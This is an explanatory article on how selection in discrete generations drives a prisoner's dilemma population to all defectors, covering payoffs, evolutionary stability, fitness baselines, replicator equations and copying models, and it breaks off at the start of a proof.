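# How selection in discrete generations drives a prisoner's dilemma population to all defectors

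## The prisoner's dilemma as a contest between types in a population

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom cooperates or defects without knowing what the other will do. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors earn less than two cooperators. Historians usually credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950 (*Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997). The name comes from a story the mathematician Albert Tucker told an audience of psychologists, in which a prosecutor tempts two accomplices to confess against each other.

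Evolutionary game theory places the prisoner's dilemma in a population whose members inherit their strategies rather than choose them. Some inherit cooperation and others inherit defection. They meet at random, play once, and leave offspring of their own type in numbers that depend on their payoffs. If both types are present at the start, the share of cooperators falls in every generation and tends to zero, even though a population of only cooperators would leave more offspring than one of only defectors. This result depends on assumptions about payoffs, meetings and inheritance, and it can fail in populations where they don't hold.

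### The payoffs

Four payoffs define the game. The table shows the payoff to the player whose move labels the row, using the values from the running example.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

R is the reward for mutual cooperation, and P is the punishment for mutual defection. T is the temptation, the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, and S is the sucker's payoff, for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

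If the other player cooperates, defecting earns T instead of R (5 instead of 3). If the other player defects, defecting earns P instead of S (1 instead of 0). Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more whatever the opponent does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, players need to know only their own payoffs to reason this way.

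The argument that defection dominates uses only T > R and P > S, not the remaining inequality, R > P. If we swap the values of R and P in the example, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 3 each. Defection still earns more against a cooperator (5 rather than 1) and against a defector (3 rather than 0), but two players who both defect now do better than if they had both cooperated. R > P creates the dilemma because it means that two players who each make the sensible choice do worse than if they had both cooperated.

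Some authors also require 2R > T + S because they have repeated play in mind. Two players who meet repeatedly could take turns, with one defecting while the other cooperates, and each would average (T + S)/2 per round. In the running example that is 2.5, less than the 3 they would get by always cooperating. If T were 7, the average would be 3.5, so taking turns would beat steady cooperation, even though T > R > P > S would still hold and defection would still dominate.

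The condition also matters in a single round, though less. With T at 7, two players who each independently cooperate with probability 5/6 can expect about 3.08 each, slightly more than they would get from mutual cooperation. Defection is still dominant, so cooperators decline in a population that plays once whether or not the condition holds.

### From players to types

The idea of treating strategies as types in a population, rather than as choices made by players, came from a puzzle about animal fights. In many snake species the males wrestle each other without using their fangs, and biologists had usually explained such restraint as good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, argued that it could benefit the individual animal. They simulated 2,000 contests for every pairing of five fighting strategies and treated the payoffs as contributions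 to reproductive success. Against a "Hawk", which always fought dangerously, another Hawk averaged −19.5, while a "Mouse", which fled at the first dangerous move, averaged 19.5, so a population of Hawks would not last. According to Grodwohl and Parker (2023), in *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, the idea began in a long manuscript that George Price put aside after its referee, John Maynard Smith, suggested cuts. The 1973 paper had no general rule for how a population changes over time. Peter Taylor, a mathematician who had heard Maynard Smith lecture in Canada in 1975, set out to find one. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, let each strategy's payoff set the growth rate of its users, and gave both continuous and discrete versions of the dynamic.

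The two-type model deliberately simplifies the biology by assuming that each individual either cooperates or defects all its life and that its offspring do the same. Taylor and Jonker assumed haploid organisms, which carry a single copy of each gene, so that mixing two parents' genes could not blur the types. Most animals are not haploid, and the biologist Alan Grafen used the term "phenotypic gambit" for modelling them as if they were. Some geneticists doubted the method. Grodwohl and Parker report that Richard Lewontin, a leading population geneticist of the time, came to distrust it after a visitor to his laboratory found that its answers rarely matched the stable equilibria of explicit genetic models. Maynard Smith conceded that the approach was "a bit hand-waving" but replied that nobody was ever going to know the detailed genetics of animal behaviour.

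Because individuals no longer choose whether to cooperate, the payoffs now represent contributions to fitness, the expected number of offspring of an individual of a given type, written f_C for cooperators and f_D for defectors. A player deciding whether to defect needs only the order of the payoffs, and would make the same decision with T at 5 or at 500. In a population, the sizes of the payoffs also matter because they determine how fast one type outgrows the other.

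Fitness also includes a baseline, F0, which does not come from the game and which the model assumes is the same for both types. In *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) argue that natural populations are very likely to violate this assumption often, and that the theory's standard predictions then mislead. In one of their examples, a model in which the numbers of both types can rise and fall, the interaction payoffs keep the order of a prisoner's dilemma, but cooperators persist alongside defectors once their growth rate in the absence of any interaction is more than 25 per cent higher. The inequalities T > R > P > S are therefore enough to eliminate cooperators only if the game is the only source of differences in fitness.

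The argument also requires that a cooperator be no more likely than a defector to meet a cooperative partner. In a well-mixed population, everyone meets cooperators and defectors in proportion to their shares, so if x is the share of cooperators, an individual of either type meets a cooperator with probability x. For this to hold, the population must be large. Among ten individuals, five of each type, a cooperator has four cooperators among its nine possible partners, while a defector has five. In a population of millions, the difference is negligible.

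Under these assumptions, Tarnita and Traulsen interpret the payoff inequalities in terms of populations. T > R and P > S mean that a defector does better than a cooperator who faces the same kind of partner in the same population. R > P means that a population of all cooperators would do better than a population of all defectors. But a type's share changes only when its members leave more or fewer offspring than the others around them, so a cooperator living among defectors gains nothing from how well a population of pure cooperators would do. R > P, which produced the dilemma between two players, therefore has no influence on which type spreads. It affects only how well off the population is along the way.

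The model includes selection but not mutation or migration. Selection here is only the change in each type's share of the population when one type leaves more offspring than the other, so it cannot introduce an absent type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) notes that a population of only cooperators will therefore cooperate forever, even though cooperation is strictly dominated. Defectors can take over only if the population starts with both types.

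A model of selection can use discrete or overlapping generations. With discrete generations, all individuals reproduce together and then die, as annual plants do, so the next generation consists entirely of their offspring. An update equation gives each type's new share of the population from the old one. With overlapping generations, births and deaths happen all the time, parents live alongside their offspring, and the shares change smoothly according to a differential equation. Much of the literature uses the smooth version because it is easier to handle. The population described here has discrete generations, which affects what we can conclude from the definitions that follow.

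### Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. It is strict if any player who switched alone would do worse. Mutual defection is a strict Nash equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation while the other defects drops from P = 1 to S = 0. No other outcome in the table is a Nash equilibrium. When both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting alone, and when only one cooperates, that player can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting.

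This concept is slightly too weak for populations. In a game with strategies A and B, for example, two players of A might earn 2 each while every other pair earns 1 each. Everyone playing B is a Nash equilibrium, since a lone A earns 1, just as the Bs do. But because the As earn no less than the Bs, selection doesn't remove them. Their number can grow by chance, and once As meet each other, they earn 2 and spread.

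Maynard Smith and Price closed this gap with the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: roughly, a strategy such that, when most of the population uses it, no rare mutant strategy has higher fitness. Write E(I, J) for the expected payoff to strategy I against strategy J. Then I is an ESS if, for every other strategy J, one of these holds:

- E(I, I) > E(J, I)
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J)

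While mutants are rare, nearly everyone's partner plays I, so payoffs against the mutant J matter only when I and J do equally well against I. Every ESS is also a Nash equilibrium, though Maynard Smith did not take the idea from Nash. Grodwohl and Parker report that he replied "Who is Nash?" when asked why he never cited him.

Defection is an ESS without the tie-break, because a defector earns P = 1 against a defector and a cooperator earns S = 0. A mutant that cooperated only some of the time, with probability p, would earn 1 − p against a defector, which is still less than 1. If P and S were equal, the tie-break would apply, and defection would still be an ESS because T > R. Cooperation is not an ESS, because a defector among cooperators earns 5 while they earn 3.

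In the prisoner's dilemma, defectors take over from any starting mix of the two types because defection is dominant: a defector earns more than a cooperator against either kind of partner, and therefore earns more on average at every value of x. Showing that defection is an ESS would not be enough, because an ESS only has to keep out rare mutants when nearly everyone already uses it. If T in the running example is lowered from 5 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, defection is still an ESS, because P is still greater than S. But cooperation is now an ESS too, and cooperators earn more on average when they make up more than half the population, so where the population ends up depends on where it starts.

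Taylor and Jonker proved that under their continuous dynamic an ESS is always stable, apart from degenerate cases, meaning that a population near it returns to it. They found that this is not always true in discrete generations, because the whole population moves at once and can overshoot. They gave a game with three strategies in which equal shares of all three form an ESS. Under continuous change the population spirals slowly in towards that mixture, but in discrete generations each step can move it slightly outwards, and it may not settle. A game with two types cannot produce spirals, but the example is still a reason not to infer the fate of cooperators in discrete generations from the fact that defection is an ESS. To find their fate, one has to work out the two fitnesses at each value of x and follow the shares from one generation to the next.

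## Computing the fitness of cooperators and defectors

In a well-mixed population, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and earns R, or meets a defector with probability 1 − x and earns S. On average it earns xR + (1 − x)S. A defector has the same chances of meeting each type, but earns T from a cooperator and P from another defector. Adding the baseline F0 to each average gives the two fitnesses:

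f_C = F0 + xR + (1 − x)S

f_D = F0 + xT + (1 − x)P

A cooperator that plays once earns either R or S, but in a large population these differences average out, so the mean number of offspring per cooperator is very close to f_C.

Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, weighted payoffs by population shares in the same way. He also explained that food, injury and lost time, which have no natural common unit, can be measured on one scale because each affects how many offspring an animal leaves. On this scale, R = 3 means that a cooperator who meets another cooperator gains three expected offspring.

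### The fitness gap

Subtracting f_C from f_D removes F0, which is the same for both types, and leaves

f_D − f_C = x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S)

This is a weighted average of T − R, the advantage of defecting on a cooperator, and P − S, the advantage of defecting on a defector. Both are positive in a prisoner's dilemma, and the weights x and 1 − x are never negative and add up to 1. The gap is therefore positive at every x, and never smaller than the lesser of the two advantages. In the running example it is 2x + (1 − x), or 1 + x. With F0 = 0, the fitnesses are:

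| Share of cooperators, x | f_C | f_D | Gap, f_D − f_C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Within each row, the defector has higher fitness than the cooperator. A cooperator in the top row has almost twice the fitness of a defector in the bottom row, but this doesn't help cooperators, because individuals compete only with others in the same generation.

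The argument needs both inequalities. *The Durability of Public Goods Changes the Dynamics and Nature* (Brown and Taddei, 2007) gives an example of the snowdrift game, where S > P, with T = 1.5, R = 1, S = 0.5 and P = 0. The gap is then x − 0.5, so cooperators are fitter when they make up less than half the population.

### Choosing a baseline

A model with discrete generations needs a baseline large enough to keep the number of offspring non-negative, because payoffs can be negative. For example, Brown and Taddei scale their payoffs so that R = 1 and P = 0, and one of their prisoner's dilemmas has T = 1.6 and S = −0.5. When a tenth of the population cooperates, a cooperator's expected payoff is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.35. This is not a problem in their continuous equation, which depends only on differences between payoffs.

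The lowest fitness in a prisoner's dilemma is F0 + S, that of a cooperator surrounded by defectors, so F0 must be at least −S, or 0.5 in this example. *Scaling limits for Moran processes on metric strategy spaces* (2026) has the stricter requirement that fitness always be above zero. It studies the Moran process, in which individuals reproduce one at a time with probabilities proportional to their fitness. If everyone's fitness were zero, calculating those probabilities would require dividing by zero. Setting F0 to −S avoids that problem here because defectors in a population of defectors still have positive fitness, F0 + P, but a lone cooperator among them would leave no offspring.

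Maynard Smith's paper shows why a baseline also makes biological sense. In his model of contests that the more persistent animal wins, the average payoff at equilibrium is zero. He admitted that this looked absurd, since animals that spent all the energy in their food on fighting for it would die. He answered that the payoff for winning is the difference between what the winner and the loser get. When two birds compete for a territory, the loser may still breed in a worse habitat, so the prize is only the extra breeding success that the better territory offers. In the notation used here, the offspring that a bird could have raised in the worse habitat are part of F0.

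Raising the baseline F0 leaves the fitness gap unchanged but brings the ratio q = f_C/f_D closer to 1, so cooperators decline more slowly in discrete generations. In the running example at x = 0.5, cooperators have 1.5 offspring and defectors have 3 when F0 = 0, so q is 0.5. When F0 = 9, they have 10.5 and 12, so q is 0.875.

Subtracting S from every payoff changes the baseline, which changes q in discrete generations. With no other baseline, payoffs of 14, 12, 10 and 9 give a q of 0.875 at x = 0.5, while payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which have the same gaps, give 0.5. *An optimal strategy to solve the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bravetti and Padilla, 2018) in effect makes this subtraction when it sets S = 0 "without loss of generality", which is correct for the continuous equation it starts from but not for discrete generations.

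### Selection strength

Many models replace F0 with a number w between 0 and 1, the strength (or intensity) of selection, and write

fitness = 1 − w + w × payoff

*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) describes fitness as a mixture of a background fitness of 1 and the payoff from the game. At w = 0 everyone has the same fitness, so there is no selection, and at w = 1 fitness equals the payoff.

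This form is equivalent to adding a baseline of F0 = (1 − w)/w to the payoff. Factoring out w gives w × [(1 − w)/w + payoff], and w cancels from the ratio because it is the same for both types. A selection strength of 0.1 corresponds to a baseline of 9, and at x = 0.5 the fitnesses in the running example are 1.05 and 1.2, which again give q = 0.875. The gap is now 0.15 instead of the 1.5 in the baseline form, so gaps from the two forms are not comparable.

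If S is negative, w can be at most 1/(1 − S), which is 2/3 when S = −0.5. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) uses the same formula, with a selection strength that keeps every player's fitness positive.

Theorists often assume weak selection, with w close to 0. McAvoy, Rao and Hauert (2021), in *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors*, give the usual reason, which is that an organism has so many traits that a difference in one is unlikely to affect its reproduction much. They also give a counterexample, the peppered moth in industrial England, where soot covered the trees and colour came to matter far more than other traits.

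Fitness can instead be an exponential function of payoff, e^(w × payoff), which is always positive. Adding a constant K to every payoff multiplies both fitnesses by e^(wK), which leaves their ratio unchanged, so a shared baseline has no effect. McAvoy and colleagues proved that the exponential is the only function that meets five conditions, one of which is that a payoff everyone receives should not affect competition. Whether that condition is reasonable depends on the biology. The linear form is better if the game adds a few offspring to those an animal would have had anyway, because a large baseline then dilutes the game's effect. The exponential is better if a shared advantage raises everyone's reproduction by the same proportion.

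When selection is weak, choosing the linear or exponential form makes little difference. In the running example, at x = 0.5 and w = 0.1, q is 0.875 with the linear form and 0.861 with the exponential. The difference is larger at w = 1, where q is 0.5 with the linear form and 0.22 with the exponential.

According to *The mechanics of stochastic slowdown in evolutionary games* (2012), no natural law fixes how payoff turns into fitness, except that more payoff must mean more fitness. Any increasing function F keeps F(T) above F(R) and F(P) above F(S), so defectors have the higher fitness at every x, whether the modeller applies F to each type's average payoff or to the payoff from each meeting and then takes the average.

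### The donation game

In the donation game, a cooperator gives up a payoff of c so that its partner gains b, and a defector does nothing. Two cooperators each earn R = b − c, and two defectors each earn P = 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns S = −c and the defector earns T = b. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever b > c > 0. Coggan and Page (2022) use it in *The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models* to describe tumour cells that secrete growth factors, substances that prompt cells to divide. A cell uses energy to make them, and its neighbours benefit whether or not they make any themselves.

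The two fitnesses are

f_C = F0 + bx − c

f_D = F0 + bx

Everyone receives bx on average, and cooperators also lose c, so defectors' fitness is higher by c at every x. Coggan and Page call this property equal gains from switching, because a player who changes from cooperating to defecting gains the same amount whatever the partner does. The running example lacks this property. Defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so no values of b and c can reproduce its fitness gaps.

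In the continuous equation that Coggan and Page derive, the benefit b disappears and only the cost c affects how fast cooperators decline. In discrete generations b still matters, because it raises the fitness of both types and so changes q, the ratio of cooperator fitness to defector fitness. With b = 3, c = 1 and F0 = 1, defectors' fitness is always 1 higher than cooperators', but q is 0.23 when a tenth of the population cooperates and 0.73 when nine tenths do.

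The lowest payoff is −c, so the baseline must be at least c. *Cellular cooperation with shift updating and repulsion* sets c at 1 and, when selection is strong, adds 1 to every payoff, which raises the payoff for cooperating with a defector from −1 to 0.

### Finite populations

In a population of N individuals, of whom i cooperate, a cooperator's N − 1 possible partners are i − 1 cooperators and N − i defectors. A defector's are i cooperators and N − i − 1 defectors. The fitnesses are

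f_C = F0 + [(i − 1)R + (N − i)S]/(N − 1)

f_D = F0 + [iT + (N − i − 1)P]/(N − 1)

Subtracting and collecting terms gives

f_D − f_C = [i(T − R) + (N − i)(P − S) + (R − P)]/(N − 1)

The first two terms correspond to those in the large-population formula. The third, R − P, arises because nobody plays against themselves. If they did, a cooperator would earn an extra R and a defector an extra P. Excluding self-play therefore lowers the cooperator's payoff by R and the defector's by only P, which widens the gap between them. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, calculated payoffs with and without self-play and found that the correction vanishes when self-play is allowed.

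In the running example, with five cooperators, five defectors and F0 = 0, f_C is 12/9 and f_D is 29/9. The gap is 17/9, or about 1.89, compared with about 1.504 for 500 of each and 1.5 in a very large population. In the donation game, the gap in a finite population simplifies to c + b/(N − 1). The b/(N − 1) term arises because cooperators don't donate to themselves, so each defector has one more potential donor than each cooperator has.

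All three terms of the gap are positive in a prisoner's dilemma, so defectors have the higher fitness in any mixed population of any size. In other games the third term can reverse the result. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) gives an example in which type A earns 3.1 against A and 1.02 against B, while type B earns 3 against A and 1 against B. A does better against either opponent and takes over a very large population. But in a population of 21 or fewer, B has the higher fitness in every mixture, because an A individual has one fewer A to meet than a B individual does, and this lowers its payoff by more than its small advantage in each meeting raises it. A has the higher fitness in every mixture only in populations of 102 or more.

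Taylor and colleagues connect this with spite, behaviour that harms an opponent as well as benefiting oneself. Spite works best in a population of two, where the opponent is the only competitor. With one cooperator and one defector, R and P drop out of the formula for the gap, leaving T − S.

### Common errors

Fitness is compared per head, and a frequent mistake is to compare the two types' total earnings instead. In the running example, with no baseline and 900 cooperators in a population of 1,000, cooperators earn 2.7 per head and defectors earn 4.6. The cooperators earn more in total, 2,430 compared with 460, only because there are nine times as many of them.

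Comparing the two players in a single meeting is also misleading. A defector always earns more than the cooperator it meets, since T > S, but the fitness gap depends on T − R and P − S. In the earlier example with T lowered to 2, a defector earns 2 and the cooperator it meets earns 0, yet cooperators earn more on average when in the majority. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) identifies the same pattern in larger groups as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every mixed group reverses in the overall average. The reversal is possible because cooperators can make up their losses in groups that contain no defectors.

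The labels of the two types are also easy to swap. The course notes *Introduction to Game Theory* give the finite-population payoffs for hawks and doves under each other's names, although the computer program at the end has them correct. Setting x to 1 and then to 0 exposes this kind of mistake. When x = 1, f_C should equal F0 + R and f_D should equal F0 + T, and when x = 0, they should equal F0 + S and F0 + P.

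Some models add up an individual's payoffs over all its games instead of averaging them. Taylor and colleagues do this, but it doesn't change the fitness ratio in their model because everyone plays N − 1 games and there is no baseline. With a baseline, the two methods give different ratios. In the population of ten with five of each type, adding F0 = 9 to the average payoffs gives a q of 0.85, but adding it to the totals of 12 and 29 gives 0.55, because the totals are nine times the averages while the baseline stays the same.

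## Calculating the next generation

Suppose a population contains n_C cooperators and n_D defectors. Each cooperator leaves f_C offspring on average, all of them cooperators, and each defector leaves f_D, all of them defectors. The parents then die, so the next generation consists of n_C f_C cooperators and n_D f_D defectors. The new share of cooperators, x', is their number divided by the new total:

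x' = n_C f_C / (n_C f_C + n_D f_D)

Dividing the top and bottom by the old population size turns head counts into shares:

x' = x f_C / [x f_C + (1 − x) f_D]

A type's new share is its old share times its fitness, divided by the population's average fitness. This is the fitness-proportional rule, or discrete replicator equation. In a mixed population, average fitness lies between the cooperators' fitness, f_C, and the defectors' fitness, f_D. Since f_C is lower, the cooperators' share falls.

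Suppose a population with the payoffs of the running example starts with 500 cooperators and 500 defectors. With F0 = 0, cooperators have a fitness of 1.5 and defectors 3, so the next generation has 500 × 1.5 = 750 cooperators and 500 × 3 = 1,500 defectors. The cooperators' new share is 750/2,250, or 0.333. With F0 = 1, the fitnesses are 2.5 and 4, so the next generation has 1,250 cooperators and 2,000 defectors, and the cooperators' share is 1,250/3,250, or 0.385. In both cases the number of cooperators grows, but their share falls from 0.5.

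No population can double every generation for long. If only 1,000 of the young survive, and both types are equally likely to survive, both head counts shrink by the same factor and the cooperators' share doesn't change. With F0 = 0, about 333 of the survivors are cooperators. The Wright–Fisher process keeps the population size fixed and draws a parent for each new individual at random, with probability proportional to fitness. The number of cooperators then varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 15 in this example. *Replicator equations induced by microscopic processes in nonoverlapping population playing bimatrix games* (2021) derives discrete replicator equations from this process by letting the population become infinitely large, which removes the effect of chance.

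### The odds form

Dividing the new number of cooperators by the new number of defectors gives a simpler equation:

new odds = old odds × q

The odds of cooperation are n_C/n_D, and q is f_C/f_D. Average fitness cancels out because it divides both shares equally. ICTS's *Selection Notes 2*, a handout on population genetics, uses the same step to remove the "annoying term" in the denominator. The share of cooperators is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

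In the running example with F0 = 0, the odds start at 1 and q is 0.5, so the new odds are 0.5, or one cooperator for every two defectors. At x = 1/3, fitness is 1 for cooperators and 7/3 for defectors, so q is 3/7. The odds become 3/14, and the cooperators' share becomes 3/17, or 0.176.

If the relative fitness of the types never changes, their ratio changes geometrically and its logarithm changes linearly over time (Barton 2016). In the prisoner's dilemma, q usually depends on x, so it has to be recalculated each generation.

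### The running example over five generations

With F0 = 0, f_C is 3x and f_D is 1 + 4x, and the rule becomes

x' = 3x² / (1 + 3x − x²)

With F0 = 1, both fitnesses are higher by 1, and it becomes

x' = x(1 + 3x) / (2 + 3x − x²)

| Generation | x, with F0 = 0 | q, with F0 = 0 | x, with F0 = 1 | q, with F0 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.429 | 0.385 | 0.609 |
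| 2 | 0.176 | 0.310 | 0.276 | 0.589 |
| 3 | 0.062 | 0.150 | 0.183 | 0.567 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.113 | 0.546 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.065 | 0.529 |

The shares in the two columns start close together and end far apart. A cooperator that meets a defector leaves no offspring when F0 = 0, and once cooperators are rare, almost every partner is a defector. When F0 = 1, the same cooperator leaves one offspring and a defector that meets a defector leaves two, so q never falls below a half.

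### Payoffs as net growth

Taylor and Jonker derived their discrete equation from head counts too, but they measured payoff as net growth, the number of individuals that each individual adds to the population. One that dies without offspring has a payoff of −1, and one that exactly replaces itself has a payoff of 0. If r is the payoff, n individuals become n(1 + r), and the share of cooperators becomes

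x' = x(1 + r_C) / (1 + average r)

Taylor and Jonker's equation is the fitness-proportional rule with a baseline of 1. If the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are read as net growth, it produces the F0 = 1 columns of the table. To get the F0 = 0 columns, one would have to enter 4, 2, 0 and −1 instead.

A payoff table and an equation taken from different sources may use different conventions, and the mismatch is easy to miss. Here it would change the forecast for the fourth generation from 0.010 to 0.113, or the reverse. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) uses a constant c, called a "background payoff", instead of a fixed baseline of 1, and requires only that c be large enough to keep fitness positive.

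### The procedure

The whole calculation takes a few lines:

```
choose T, R, P, S, F0, a starting x and a number of generations
for each generation:
    fC = F0 + x*R + (1 - x)*S
    fD = F0 + x*T + (1 - x)*P
    check: fC >= 0 and fD >= 0
    C = x*fC
    D = (1 - x)*fD
    check: C + D > 0
    new_x = C / (C + D)
    new_y = D / (C + D)
    check: new_x + new_y = 1, apart from rounding error
    check: new_x < x, if x was between 0 and 1
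    x = new_x
```

All of the checks are needed. In Brown and Taddei's example, a tenth of the population cooperates and, without a baseline, f_C is −0.35 and f_D is 0.16. The rule gives new shares of −0.32 and 1.32. These add up to 1, and x has fallen, so only the check on fitness catches the error. The check that x falls catches a payoff table entered with its rows and columns swapped, which gives cooperators T when they meet defectors.

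Mistyped payoffs can pass every check. *Off-line synthesis of evolutionarily stable normative systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2018) uses the same rule to model how norms spread among software agents, and illustrates it with a prisoner's dilemma. The paper's table has P = 1 and S = 0, but its text has P = 2 and S = 1. Both versions are prisoner's dilemmas, and x falls in both. With F0 = 0, however, the first step from x = 0.5 gives 0.333 with the table's values and 0.364 with the text's. Calculating the first generation by hand is the best way to catch such mistakes.

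Ready-made software may leave out the baseline, F0. *Discrete Replicator dynamics*, in the documentation for the Python game theory library Nashpy, gives an equation with no separate term for it, but adding F0 to all four payoffs has the same effect. The documentation also describes how to round to whole individuals at every step. In a population of 1,000, rounding would remove the last cooperators in generation 5 of the F0 = 0 example, whereas the unrounded rule leaves a cooperator share of 0.0003.

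### From generations to continuous time

Subtracting x from both sides of the fitness-proportional rule gives the change in one generation:

x' − x = −x(1 − x)(f_D − f_C) / (average fitness)

Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, show how this leads to a differential equation. They let a generation last δ units of time and treat the payoff u as net growth per unit of time, so that fitness over one generation is 1 + δu. The change per unit of time is then

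(x' − x)/δ = −x(1 − x)(u_D − u_C) / (1 + δ × average u)

As δ shrinks towards zero, the denominator approaches 1 and the left side becomes a rate of change:

dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(u_D − u_C)

This is the continuous replicator equation for two types. In the running example, u_D − u_C is 1 + x, so dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x).

If the share of cooperators starts at x = 0.5, it falls to 0.385 after a single generation lasting one unit of time. Dividing the same unit of time into ten equal generations lowers the final share to 0.238, and dividing it into a hundred lowers it to 0.211. The continuous equation gives 0.208. The share falls further with shorter generations because the offspring start reproducing sooner, much as interest builds up faster when a bank adds it more often.

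Shortening the generations is equivalent to raising the baseline and counting more steps. Dividing 1 + δu by δ gives 1/δ + u, so a generation of a tenth of a unit corresponds to F0 = 10. The continuous equation therefore also describes weak selection. *Replicator dynamics as the large population limit of a discrete Moran process* (2025) similarly proves that the Moran process approaches the continuous replicator equation as the population grows and selection weakens.

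Each discrete generation multiplies the odds of cooperation by f_C/f_D. In continuous time, the odds change at a rate equal to the odds times f_C − f_D, according to the "quotient rule" in *A Structure-Preserving Rational Integrator for the Replicator Dynamics on the Probability Simplex* (Pezzella, 2025). The baseline affects the ratio but cancels out of the difference, so the continuous equation doesn't include how much of an animal's reproduction depends on the game.

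The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version that retains some of this information, with the right-hand side divided by average fitness. It credits this version to Taylor and Jonker, but their continuous equation has no such division. With two types, the population moves in the same direction under both equations, but at different speeds. The table compares them with the discrete rule, starting from x = 0.5 and counting one generation as one unit of time.

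| | F0 = 0, after 1 | F0 = 0, after 5 | F0 = 1, after 1 | F0 = 1, after 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-proportional rule | 0.333 | 0.0003 | 0.385 | 0.065 |
| Continuous, divided by average fitness | 0.335 | 0.017 | 0.387 | 0.088 |
| Continuous, not divided | 0.208 | 0.004 | 0.208 | 0.004 |

The divided version is very accurate for the first generation. By the fifth, with F0 = 0, it predicts more than fifty times as many cooperators as the discrete rule does, because the discrete rule by then removes nearly all the remaining cooperators in a single step. Either equation correctly predicts the direction of change in this game, but calculating the number of generations requires the discrete rule.

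In other games the approximation can get even the long-run outcome wrong. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos studied congestion games, in which an option becomes less attractive as more players choose it. They found that the biological rule described here always settles at an equilibrium, but two learning rules with the same continuous limit can become chaotic when the steps are large. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that dominated strategies can survive under the discrete rule. This happens only to a strategy dominated by a mixture of others, which requires more than two types. Cooperation can't survive this way in the prisoner's dilemma, because defection alone dominates it.

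### Copying instead of inheriting

In Taylor and Jonker's equations, strategies can spread because parents pass them to their offspring or because individuals switch to strategies that are doing well. In the second case, nobody has to be born or die. Fitness then measures how readily others copy an individual, and x' is the share of cooperators after a round of copying.

*Deriving the replicator mutator dynamic from conditional imitation* describes a simple process of this kind. A learner looks at a random member of the population, the teacher, and adopts the teacher's type with a probability equal to the teacher's fitness. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the fitnesses in the running example need rescaling. Dividing them by 5 gives 0.3 for cooperators and 0.6 for defectors at x = 0.5, with F0 = 0. If 1,000 learners each look at one teacher, about 500 see a cooperator and 150 of them copy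 it, while about 500 see a defector and 300 of them copy it. A third of the 450 learners who copy become cooperators, which matches the 0.333 from the fitness-proportional rule.

The remaining 550 learners keep their old types, however, and half of them are cooperators. The whole population therefore has 150 + 275 = 425 cooperators, so if each learner looks at only one teacher, the share of cooperators falls only to 0.425. For the share to reach 0.333, learners who decline to copy their first teacher must keep looking until they copy someone.

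Other copying rules have the same continuous limit. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, gives an elementary proof for large populations in which individuals copy only those who earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference. The proof holds even if each payoff comes from a single game. For the same kind of copying, Schlag (1994), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, describes the replicator dynamics only as an approximation "in the short run". In discrete rounds, these rules may differ from the fitness-proportional rule.

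Copying works like inheritance only if the learner acquires the teacher's type, not just one of the teacher's actions. When everyone either always cooperates or always defects, one action reveals the type. A player who cooperates only with certain partners is harder to copy, because a learner who sees one act of cooperation may infer the wrong strategy. *Deriving the replicator mutator dynamic from conditional imitation* treats such errors as mutations. If some learners who tried to copy defectors became cooperators by mistake, cooperators would keep reappearing and their share would not fall to zero.

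Learners must also see how well others are doing and respond to it. *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020) tested this with 144 participants, who played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on small grids. Eighty could see what their neighbours had earned, and 64 could see only what their neighbours had done. Those who could see earnings tended to copy more successful neighbours, especially when the difference was large, though earlier experiments had given mixed results. Cooperation fell in both groups, from about half of all choices to around 30 per cent within about ten rounds. Because it fell even among participants who could not compare earnings, a decline in cooperation is not in itself evidence that people are copying success.

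## Proving that cooperators vanish, and how fast

The share of cooperators falls in every generation, but that alone doesn't prove that it tends to zero. A sequence such as 0.6, 0.55, 0.525 can fall at every step and never get below 0.5. We can rule this out by showing that each generation removes at least some fixed proportion of the remaining cooperators. This is easy to show using the odds of cooperation.

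### The proof

Each generation multiplies the odds by q, the ratio of cooperators' fitness to defectors' fitness. Grouping the terms by the type of partner gives

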